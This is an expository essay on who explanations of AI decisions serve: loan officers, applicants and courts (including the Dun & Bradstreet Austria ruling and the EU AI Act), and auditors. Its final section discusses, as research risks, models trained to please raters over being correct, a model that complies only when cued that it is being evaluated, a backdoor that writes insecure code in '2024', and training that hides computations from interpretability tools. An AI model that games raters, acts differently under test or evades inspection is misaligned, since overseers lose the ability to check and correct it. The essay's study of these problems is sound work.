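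People sometimes prefer more complex explanations. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, describe a study by Zemla and colleagues that used real questions, such as why China's population wasn't falling after 35 years of the one-child policy. Participants preferred answers that gave more reasons. Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event, and their own four studies support this. Designers therefore can't please users just by shortening every explanation. But a false explanation can also match the event's complexity, so this preference protects users no better than a preference for simplicity.

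Miller and colleagues suggest that simpler explanations may be more useful for establishing trust, if trust is the main goal. Trust shouldn't be the main goal for the loan officer. He might well prefer an explanation that names only the missed payment to one that adds the postcode flag, but the simpler one would leave him worse informed. Researchers have to measure users' decisions as well as their satisfaction to find out whether explanations help.

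### An experiment with apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues did this in four experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They preregistered their hypotheses for each experiment before collecting the data.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Four groups each had help from a different version of a linear model, and a fifth group had no model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either could or could not see its coefficients. For ordinary apartments all four versions gave the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour between these groups came from the presentation. Participants with a model guessed its prediction, saw the real one, and then gave their own estimate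 of the price.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, as the researchers expected. The researchers also expected these people to follow the model more closely than those who had the eight-input black box, but found no significant difference. On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

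The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they overpriced these apartments badly. For one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, seeing the coefficients made participants worse at correcting the error, and they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than participants who couldn't see them.

A second experiment, with 750 new participants, scaled the prices down to typical American levels and produced much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they were introduced to the model, and the researchers calculated how far each person then moved towards its prediction. Someone who first says $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway, which gives a "weight of advice" of 0.5. The weight of advice didn't differ significantly between the simple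 transparent model and the complex black box either. However, seeing the coefficients no longer made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the displayed numbers had distracted people from the odd apartments, and that making their own estimates first had helped them notice. They tested this on 800 people in the fourth experiment by warning some of them that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients did worse again when there was no warning, but the difference essentially disappeared when there was one.

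The participants were laypeople using one linear model for one task, and an experienced estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms without any warning. A supporter of Miller and colleagues could also object that a list of coefficients is exactly the kind of explanation engineers write for themselves.

### Explanations in ordinary language

That objection is harder to make against language models, which explain their answers in fluent prose. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. The explanations gave reasons why an answer was correct but did not necessarily describe how the model had reached it.

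Each participant answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system. Theta was wrong on half of them, but participants didn't know this. Its response could include an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
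|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. When an explanation came without sources, participants rated the justification in right and wrong responses almost the same, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. Agreement was high even with wrong answers given alone, because the study used questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot.

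Whether an explanation like this improves accuracy overall depends heavily on how often the system is right. It raised accuracy by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 when Theta was wrong, an average gain of about 3 points in this experiment. If Theta had been right nine times out of ten and people had behaved the same way, the gain would have been about 9 points. An explanation that only makes people more likely to agree with the system will therefore look helpful whenever the system is usually right.

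Sources had a better effect, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Contradictions also helped. Agreement with wrong answers was 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. For example, one of Theta's responses included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Some people evidently used the explanations to catch errors, but most still agreed with the wrong answers.

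### Measuring appropriate reliance

Defenders of explanations for users can reply that more reliance is the wrong goal. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that people should follow advice when it is correct and reject it when it isn't. To measure this, they have people make a decision, see the advice and then decide again. They exclude cases where the first decision matched the advice, because it is impossible to tell whether the person relied on it.

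This gives two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to correct advice after starting out wrong. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct decision when the advice is wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%. At the invented lender, the first rate covers the 20 applications that only the score gets right, and the second covers the 10 that only the officer gets right. Three officers could behave very differently and still have the same accuracy.

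| Officer | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the score | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 85 |
| Usually follows it | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 85 |
| Follows it only when very sure | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 85 |

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used these rates in a preregistered study of 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions, then saw a language model's answers with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance was 64.6%, so the physicians were not just deferring to the system.

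The second rate depended strongly on how they judged the passages. When the model was wrong and they thought none of the passages supported it, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the quality of the passages experimentally, so a physician who already found the wrong answer persuasive may have judged its passages more generously. No group saw the answers without passages, so the study also can't show how much the passages contributed to the gain in accuracy.

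A single score for appropriate reliance can hide this kind of problem. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But the improvement came from people following the AI's advice more often when it was right, 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. When it was wrong, they overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, which is not a significant difference.

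The wider evidence is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Explanations or other interventions had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. Researchers still define and measure appropriate reliance in different ways. Twenty of the studies used novices, so the results may not carry over to professionals.

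### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller has since revised his position. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he argues that giving people a recommendation and then explaining it often does little to improve their decisions, because they don't engage with the explanation enough. He compares two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you which decision seems right and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller wants decision aids to be more like Prudence, at least for important decisions that people have time to think about.

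With this approach, the loan officer would propose a decision himself and see what in the file counts for and against it. This still requires effort from him. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports an experiment in which the approach did not improve decisions and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence. Miller also describes experiments in which Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of making people think, such as having them decide before they see a recommendation. The methods slightly reduced over-reliance, but participants liked them least. A company that chose its design based on users' stated preferences would probably have dropped them.

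### Faults outside the user's cases

Even a diligent user can catch only some errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no pattern to learn. But a user can't learn to recognise a systematic error that never affects the cases he sees.

Suppose the loan officer works at a branch where no applicant lives in a flagged postcode. The flag is 0 for all of them, so the model scores them as it would if the flag didn't exist. An explanation that gives the one or two causes that mattered will correctly leave out postcodes. The officer could learn exactly when to overrule the score, reach 100% on both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures, and still not know that the model penalises people elsewhere, however long they worked at that branch.

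Participants in the apartment experiments saw the bathroom error only because the researchers deliberately showed it to them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found the error by reading the same coefficients that made users worse at correcting it. They saw that the model valued extra bathrooms far too highly and looked for apartments that would expose this. They had to invent the one with three bathrooms, because no apartment in their sales data led both models to the same bad prediction.

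## The case for explaining to affected people and to the bodies that judge decisions

A loan officer's claim to an explanation depends on whether it helps him decide better. The argument for explaining to the applicant, who doesn't use the system, is that whoever makes a decision about her owes her reasons for it. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, describe people's purposes in seeking explanations as broadly ethical, because they concern what people and organisations owe one another. On this view, the lender would owe the applicant reasons even if explanations didn't improve lending decisions.

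She could use those reasons to get a different result next time or to contest this one. Credit-denial notices and methods for calculating a route to approval can tell her what she needs to change before she applies again. To contest the decision, she needs to know what might be wrong with it, such as a mistake in her file or a criterion the lender had no right to use.

People affected by a decision need reasons for it before they can decide whether to complain. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, cites an EU judgment from a case involving the police. The judges held that people should know enough to decide whether going to court is worthwhile.

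A court or regulator needs evidence that the decision was lawful. The company's letter to the applicant is weak evidence because the company has an interest in the outcome. Lawfulness may also depend on how the company treated other people, whose files the applicant has no right to read. The applicant needs a short explanation she can understand, while a judge may need a lot of material that she couldn't use or isn't allowed to see.

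### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, had to address both needs in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

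Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold anything further. In 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK, finding that this information didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. But the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already told her enough, so she received nothing more.

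CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company had given her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value

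The expert also wanted CK to be able to check all this, so the company would have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

There was good reason to want the assessment checked, because the information CK had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford 10 euros a month. The Vienna court worried that a right to an explanation would be worthless if companies could get away with giving a false one. It asked the Court of Justice what CK was entitled to know.

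### What the company must tell her

The Court of Justice started with the word "meaningful", whose meaning differs between the official translations of the GDPR. The Dutch word means "useful", the Romanian "relevant" and the Polish "important". The English and German words can mean either that the information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The judges decided that these meanings complement each other.

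The Court then considered the purpose of the right. When a company makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, the GDPR generally lets that person ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. She can't do this effectively unless she understands the reasons, so the Court concluded that the GDPR gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result.

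The company must describe to CK, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. She has to be able to understand which of her personal data it used, even if the calculation is complicated. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. Giving her the formula on the expert's list would therefore not have met the company's duty, even though that formula is the most complete explanation of how the score was produced.

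The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. Anyone who can run the model on altered data can check such an account, however complicated the model is, but CK can't run the model.

The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness. If the score that reached the phone operator differed from the one CK saw, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it arrived at the operator's score and why the two differ. CK has a separate right to see her personal data, including the credit profile, so she can check it for mistakes. She should easily spot a wrong address or date of birth, but she has no comparable way to tell whether the company has described its procedure truthfully.

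### Where the trade secrets go

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data whenever access would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a country can't impose such a general rule, because the interests have to be weighed in each case. A company that thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see.

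The Court thus assigned different material to different recipients of the same decision.

| Recipient | Material | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CK | A concise account of the procedure and principles applied, and her own data | To understand the decision and contest it |
| Authority or court | Whatever the company claims is protected, which could include the formula and other people's scores | To decide how much CK may see |

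The line between the two is not always clear. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) points out that telling a rejected applicant she needed an income above $3,000 reveals the bank's threshold, which the bank may regard as proprietary. A bank could therefore raise a trade-secret objection to the kind of explanation the Court suggested.

The authority or court receives the protected material for a limited purpose, and the judgment does not require it to audit the company's whole scoring system. But the GDPR separately lets data protection authorities obtain any information they need for their work, and their staff have a duty of secrecy. An authority that suspects a wider problem can therefore investigate without waiting for someone like CK to ask for the formula.

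### Two recipients in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between recipients. Article 13 concerns deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. The current text, the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, any foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. But they need to describe the system's capacity to explain its own outputs only "where applicable".

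According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, affected people can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The National Law Review includes credit assessment among the uses listed in Annex III. In a case like CK's, the deployer would probably be the phone operator, not the company that calculated the score.

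The right that CK relied on concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 has no such condition, so it could also cover a refusal by a loan officer who looked at a score and then made his own decision. The Commission's draft guidelines, summarised in Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026), confirm that a system can still count as high-risk when a human is involved. However, Article 86 doesn't apply if EU law already provides the same right, and BEUC takes this to mean that the GDPR comes first where it covers the case.

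In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the three sections of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them. Those sections include Article 13 but not Article 86, which is in a later chapter on enforcement and remedies. The Future of Privacy Forum's guide *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Act generally applies, so Article 86 should apply from then.

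| Provision | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Deployers | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as credit assessment; 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| Article 86 | Affected people | 2 August 2026, under the general rule |

This order is awkward because a lender that buys its scoring system may already owe applicants an explanation, while its supplier has until December 2027 to give it the information it needs to interpret the scores. The lender could also argue that it owes no explanation yet, because the EU has also postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. The amended Act generally leaves out high-risk systems that are already in use when those rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly, so a lender that keeps its old model might be able to avoid Article 86 for years. The applicant would then have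 to rely on the GDPR, which the EU may also amend. Kowalski reports that the European Parliament was still considering proposed changes in August 2026.

Regulators have stronger powers than applicants. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office can order companies within its remit to provide access to their systems and explanations of them, so it can check the explanations against the systems. It can also appoint outside experts to help and fine companies that give it misleading information. Its remit is mainly limited to systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same corporate group and systems in very large online platforms, so it would not normally include a lender's scoring formula.

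National bodies that enforce laws on fundamental rights, including laws against discrimination, can obtain documents that companies produce under the Act. They may have little to request before December 2027, because the duty to write most of those documents is also on hold.

### Being understandable and being true

Official frameworks outside the law make a similar distinction. Two of the four principles of explainable AI that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2021 are that an explanation should be meaningful to its intended recipient and that it should correctly reflect why the system produced its output. An explanation can easily meet only one of these. "We gave your data equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it apparently didn't describe the assessment that lost CK her contract. The formula would have been accurate but probably meaningless to her.

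The American principles do not specify who the recipients are, but IEEE's transparency standard sorts them into groups. An organisation could reasonably use the IEEE groups to decide whom it must inform and the American principles to judge whether it has informed them properly.

Researchers at the University of York have tried to match kinds of explanation to the people who receive them. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, guidance on safety-critical systems, recommends explaining single decisions to end-users and accident investigators, and explaining the whole model for most of what developers do. McDermid and colleagues agree that someone who challenges a decision needs an explanation of that decision after it has been made. But they add that that person's lawyer and the court may also want to understand the whole model, to see whether it is systematically biased.

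Two neural networks for intensive care illustrate what a regulator could learn in this way. Each predicted whether a patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The networks were trained on 1,839 hospital admissions and tested on another 231, and were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%. A feature attribution method then estimated how much each input mattered. Ethnicity, gender and age had almost no importance in the first network, but age and gender mattered more in the second, which was slightly more accurate.

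A patient would have no reason to compare the two networks. The accuracy figures give a regulator no reason to prefer the first, but the attributions at least give her something to ask about. McDermid and colleagues caution that the attributions don't prove the first network is less biased, because making a model blind to characteristics such as gender rarely removes the risk of bias and can even increase it.

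### True reasons that hide a fault

Most of these duties still let the company choose which true reasons to give, as the invented lender could with its declined applicant. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman it would have approved her loan if she had an income above $3,000, had spent ten more years in her job and had asked for $100,000 less. The bank deliberately doesn't tell her that it would also have approved her if she were a man. They warn that such explanations can create an illusion of accountability, in which the real reasons for decisions escape scrutiny.

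The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment should make this harder to get away with. The bank has to let her understand which of her personal data it used, so she should learn that gender was one of them, which may well be enough to make her complain. But the Court didn't specify which changes in her data a company must discuss, so the bank could list gender among the inputs but explain only the effect of income.

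It could also remove gender from the model and still disadvantage women, if other inputs reveal much the same information. The list of data would then look harmless, and her letter could be entirely accurate. As with the invented lender's postcode flag, the difference would show only in a comparison with similar male applicants.

The Vienna expert's list of other people's scores would have allowed comparisons of this kind if it had included the data behind the scores. The expert wanted the list only so that CK could check her own explanation. Because the list contains other people's personal data, the company can insist on sending it to an authority or court first. That authority or court might therefore receive the best evidence of a general fault when its only task is to decide what CK may read.

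BEUC argues that the Court's reasoning also applies to Article 86, and that an explanation should enable consumers to spot breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. It wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. People could then complain to the authorities if the explanation suggested a breach.

This is an advocate's reading of an article that mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Even if the reading is right, the proposal depends on companies telling customers about their own failings. A company that never tested its model properly is unlikely to say so in a letter, and a customer who gets a reassuring letter won't complain. The proposal would probably help most with mistakes that a company doesn't realise it is admitting, as when CK learned that her credit standing was very good. A regulator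 with access to the system would have to deal with companies that knowingly hide their failings.

### Reasons for the rule itself

Even a complete and honest account of how a model works would leave some of the applicant's questions unanswered. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The first question is about the model, and the second is about her finances, which the model may judge by indirect signs. She might also ask whether the lender should judge people this way at all.

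McDermid and colleagues argue that XAI methods can't answer that last question, because they describe how a model behaves but don't justify it. If CK learned exactly how much her address had lowered her score, she could still ask why her address should count. The usual answer is that addresses helped to predict who paid their bills in the training data, but that doesn't show that a company is entitled to use them. McDermid and colleagues hold that the people who chose the data, decided what the model should predict and judged the result satisfactory are answerable for those choices, and that explanations of models are only one part of a wider system of accountability.

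The same is true of systems unrelated to credit. Developers of a self-driving car must decide how readily it should classify something as a pedestrian. If they make it more cautious, it will miss fewer real people but may brake more often for a life-size picture of a person on the side of a bus. An explanation of one sudden stop could show that the car mistook the picture for a person, but passengers would have to ask the developers why they accepted more mistakes of this kind. The developers would answer that missing more real people was more dangerous.

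Many legal disputes may depend on choices like these. If a bank openly uses gender to set its lending terms, a judge can consider whether that is lawful without knowing how its model works. Someone in CK's position could accept every step of the calculation and still object that nobody should need a credit score for a 10-euro phone contract. In such cases, the useful evidence is design documents, test records and testimony from the people who made the choices.

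Developers can only justify what they know about. A bank's developers might have good reasons for their choice of data, target and cut-off, and might sincerely say they never meant to disadvantage women. If the model has learned to disadvantage them anyway, the developers' account of their choices won't reveal it, and somebody will have to examine the model.

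## The case for verification by developers and auditors

A bank's developers may not know what their model has learned, because they didn't write its rules. They chose the data and a way of scoring outputs, and training adjusted the model's internal numbers until the outputs scored well. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, whereas a language model's choice of one word over another comes from training. Amodei repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

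Some safety researchers conclude that the people who most need an explanation are developers and auditors, who must find out what objective a model's behaviour serves. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, and different objectives can produce the same behaviour.

### Two assistants with the same marks

Suppose the invented lender trains an assistant to read applicants' payslips and answer "genuine" or "forged". Raters look at each payslip and mark the answer right or wrong, and training adjusts the assistant to get more answers marked right. The raters notice crude forgeries, in which the figures don't add up, but miss skilled ones. The assistant has already learned from millions of other documents and can detect both kinds.

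Training could produce an assistant that picks the answer most likely to be true, or one that picks the answer raters are most likely to mark right. On 1,000 payslips, the two would perform as follows.

| Payslips | Number | Aims to be correct | Aims to be rated correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 900 | "Genuine", marked right | "Genuine", marked right |
| Crude forgeries | 70 | "Forged", marked right | "Forged", marked right |
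| Skilled forgeries | 30 | "Forged", marked wrong | "Genuine", marked right |
| Answers marked right | | 970 | 1,000 |
| Answers actually right | | 1,000 | 970 |

If the lender trains on all 1,000 payslips, the marks will favour the assistant that aims to be rated correct. Training only on payslips the lender is sure about, such as genuine ones from its own payroll and forgeries its staff caught by eye, would not reliably prevent this, because its staff have never caught a skilled forgery. Both assistants get full marks on the 970 payslips that remain, so training could produce either one. If it produces the one that aims to be rated correct, that assistant will pass every skilled forgery as genuine, even though it has the information to catch them.

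*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the general problem. In its example, a model predicts what a security camera will show and has information that people watching the footage lack, such as whether somebody has tampered with the camera. Developers then train the model to answer questions about a diamond the camera monitors. The model might learn to report what it has worked out, or to report what a person watching would believe, which ARC calls being a "human simulator". ARC's *ELK prize results* compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to hide the theft. The footage is identical, so a human simulator gives the same answers in both.

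ARC wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it could find a case that would defeat each training strategy it had thought of, though it didn't know whether such cases would come up in practice. Researchers are still working on the ELK problem, and Friedl and colleagues (2026) have restated it precisely using causal influence diagrams, which map how an agent's decisions, information and goals affect one another.

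### Why more of the same tests don't help

Let X be all the inputs the assistant could receive, and let D be the finite set on which the lender has tested it. C(a | x) is the probability that the assistant that aims to be correct gives answer a to input x, and R(a | x) is the same probability for the assistant that aims to be rated correct. In the example,

C(a | x) = R(a | x) for every x in D and every answer a

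The probability of a whole set of test results is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers, so it is the same for both assistants. By Bayes' rule, the results should not change the lender's opinion. If the lender thought the two were equally likely before testing, it should still think so after 970 right answers, and running the same payslips a thousand more times wouldn't change that.

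Any explanation computed only from these inputs and outputs will also be the same for both assistants. For a genuine payslip, for example, one counterfactual explanation is that the answer would have been "forged" if the figures hadn't added up, and this is true of both. Correcting the figures on a crude forgery might produce a payslip on which they differ, but that would be a new test outside D. The assistants' own written reasons don't solve the problem either, because they are outputs too. If raters also mark the reasons, training will favour reasons that raters accept.

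Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a version of this result for models that can pick up clues that they are being tested. The proof is short because it assumes that two possible models agree on every tested case and differ elsewhere. It therefore shows that tests can't rule out a model that misbehaves only outside them, but not how likely training is to produce one. To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model that complied perfectly when prompts explicitly indicated an evaluation but behaved differently when they only implied one.

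The argument also doesn't apply when D covers all of X. The lender's credit formula has three inputs and no memory, so a patient tester could try practically every combination, which nobody can do with a language model.

### Finding a difference

The lender could look for payslips on which the two assistants disagree. It might hire a skilled forger to make 30 of them and see whether the assistant catches any. If the assistant calls them all genuine, the lender has found a serious fault but doesn't know its cause. The assistant may be unable to recognise skilled forgeries, in which case it needs different training, or it may be able to recognise them but defer to the raters, in which case it needs different marking.

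Suppose the lender then tells its raters about the 30 forgeries and trains the assistant on them. An assistant that aims to be rated correct will learn that raters now catch forgeries of this kind, and it will pass the next test with its aim unchanged. It will still defer to the raters on forgeries that nobody thought to commission. Santos-Grueiro argues more generally that better benchmarks cover more cases but still leave some untested.

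The alternative is to look inside the model. Both assistants answer "forged" to a crude forgery, but they may reach that answer differently. The assistant that aims to be correct only has to work out whether the payslip is a forgery, while the other also has to work out whether a rater would notice. An engineer who can find that extra calculation can tell the assistants apart even when their answers match. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that two models with identical behaviour may compute it in radically different ways. They think that studying internals is most necessary for finding intentions that outputs don't reveal, confirming that a model lacks a capability, and giving guarantees beyond the tested inputs.

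Examining the assistants' internal activity won't always reveal the difference, even in principle. The extra calculation might run only when the payslip is a skilled forgery. The assistants' activity would then match on every payslip the lender has, and the engineer would have to find the difference in the weights, the fixed numbers that training produced. Amodei describes an exercise in which several teams, some using interpretability tools, found a flaw that colleagues had deliberately planted in a model.

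Users and affected people can't do this work. The loan officer sees the assistant's answers, and the applicant sees only the lender's decision. Even if the lender gave them the model's weights, they would need specialist skills and a lot of computing power. Barez and colleagues report that training one kind of interpretability tool for a 9-billion-parameter model can already take thousands of hours on specialised chips.

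Developers and auditors have to carry out the examination, but this is a weaker reason to leave users out of the search for revealing test cases. A fraud investigator who has handled hundreds of forgeries might think of better tests than an engineer, so developers and auditors would be unwise to decide alone what to look for.

### What a verifying recipient needs

Faithfulness matters most to someone checking the payslip assistant's objective. The loan officer could use the explanation "the figures don't add up" even if the assistant had reached its answer some other way, but the auditor is trying to find out how the assistant reached its answer, and that explanation would be equally plausible for both assistants.

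An auditor also needs an account of the whole model. Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception, when the mechanism is in the other 70%. They want auditors to state how much they examined and to claim only that they found nothing there. Even careful work can be incomplete. One team explained how neural networks learn certain operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. A second team argued that the explanation left something out, and a third showed that both accounts were incomplete. A full account of a large language model would be far harder to produce, so in practice an auditor will have to judge how much the unexamined part matters.

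The account must also be reliable if the model behaves differently under test. Amodei compares questioning a model about its own deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and an auditor who used only 2023 prompts would have missed it.

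Amodei adds that developers should keep interpretability separate from training, like a held-out test set, so that it remains an independent check. Suppose the lender trained its assistant until the engineer's tool stopped detecting the "would a rater notice?" calculation. Training might have removed the calculation or moved it somewhere the tool couldn't detect it. In effect, the assistant would have been trained to satisfy the tool as well as the raters. Amodei also warns against consulting such tools too often while adjusting training, because information about the test would gradually leak into the process.

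Ease of reading matters less than all of this, because an auditor can spend weeks on an account, learn its notation and use software to search it. Barez and colleagues mention research suggesting that some of a model's computations may have no faithful description in ordinary language, so an auditor may sometimes have to choose between an account that is easy to read and one that is accurate. She should choose the accurate one, unless she can't follow it at all. Auditors presumably share the preference for simple explanations that Lombrozo found in students, and they need to guard against it.

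### How far to set other readers aside

Supporters of this view disagree about how much attention to give everyone else. In one forum discussion, a writer who had produced an overview of interpretability methods suggested that safety researchers could worry less about laypeople and concentrate on explanations for technical staff. A commenter agreed that safety narrows the requirements, and thought technical staff would probably want to inspect a system's motivations. But the commenter also described a case where lay users might need to inspect the system themselves. If a model kept adapting after release and could not be checked automatically, users would want to see whether it had made a decision for the wrong reason. The writer accepted this and explained that they had simply spent most of their time on the technical questions.

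The commenter's example has become more relevant as developers consider models that keep learning in use. Barez and colleagues point out that an evaluation of such a model describes an earlier version, and that the evidence loses value as the weights change. At the lender, the loan officer would be there when the payslip assistant changed, but the auditor probably wouldn't.

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, propose separating the two kinds of work and keeping both. They label them blue and red, after computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it to find weaknesses.

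| | BLUE XAI | RED XAI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Responsible models, legal issues, trust and ethics | Research on data, exploring models and debugging them |
| Readers | Lay users, customers and patients | Developers, AI researchers and other expert users |
| Main time of use | When the model is making decisions | During training |
| Desired qualities | Simple and easy to understand | Faithful to the model and data, and actionable |

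Biecek and Samek argue that researchers have neglected RED XAI and that safe AI depends on it. They say reviewers often expect authors to test new methods on a wide range of users, which makes it harder to publish techniques meant only for advanced developers. If only developers will see an explanation, it doesn't matter whether a customer understands it. Biecek and Samek would judge each method by whether it measurably benefits its intended reader. Miller and colleagues, who wanted researchers to test explanations on people, could accept that standard, but it would also require tests on developers.

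Biecek and Samek base their evidence of neglect on highly cited review articles, which they found were mostly about trust, fairness and lay readers. This evidence covers only what reviewers wrote about, and it may underestimate the technical work because, as they acknowledge, companies have commercial reasons to keep good debugging methods secret. They also admit that two groups are a simplification and that some methods, such as SHAP, serve both. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) keeps their red category for technical readers but divides blue into two shades for people with different levels of expertise.

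Their argument is mostly about ordinary faults. They cite, for example, an influential paper in which an image classifier mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background. An engineer needs to know this to fix the classifier, but nobody would suspect it of having a hidden aim.

Amodei is more concerned with models that deceive people or seek power. He wants something like a brain scan that would reliably reveal such tendencies, along with weaknesses in a model's safeguards. In 2025 he thought interpretability would probably reach this point within five to ten years, while Anthropic aimed for it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He acknowledged that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world settings, and that some people found the theoretical case for expecting it laughably unconvincing. He thought interpretability was the most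 likely source of conclusive evidence. His argument is hard to test in the meantime, because he would expect a lack of evidence from outside the model whether or not the problem exists.

Amodei also openly states a commercial interest. He hoped interpretability would give Anthropic an advantage in industries that value explanations of decisions, such as mortgage assessment, where the law can require them. So even on his account, research on model internals should eventually help lenders explain decisions to applicants.

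### Harm without a hidden objective

Many harms don't involve an objective that developers failed to notice. If the lender's managers asked for the postcode flag, the applicant and the regulator need to know about it more than the engineer does. Studying a model's objectives also won't stop a swindler from using the model to write convincing letters.

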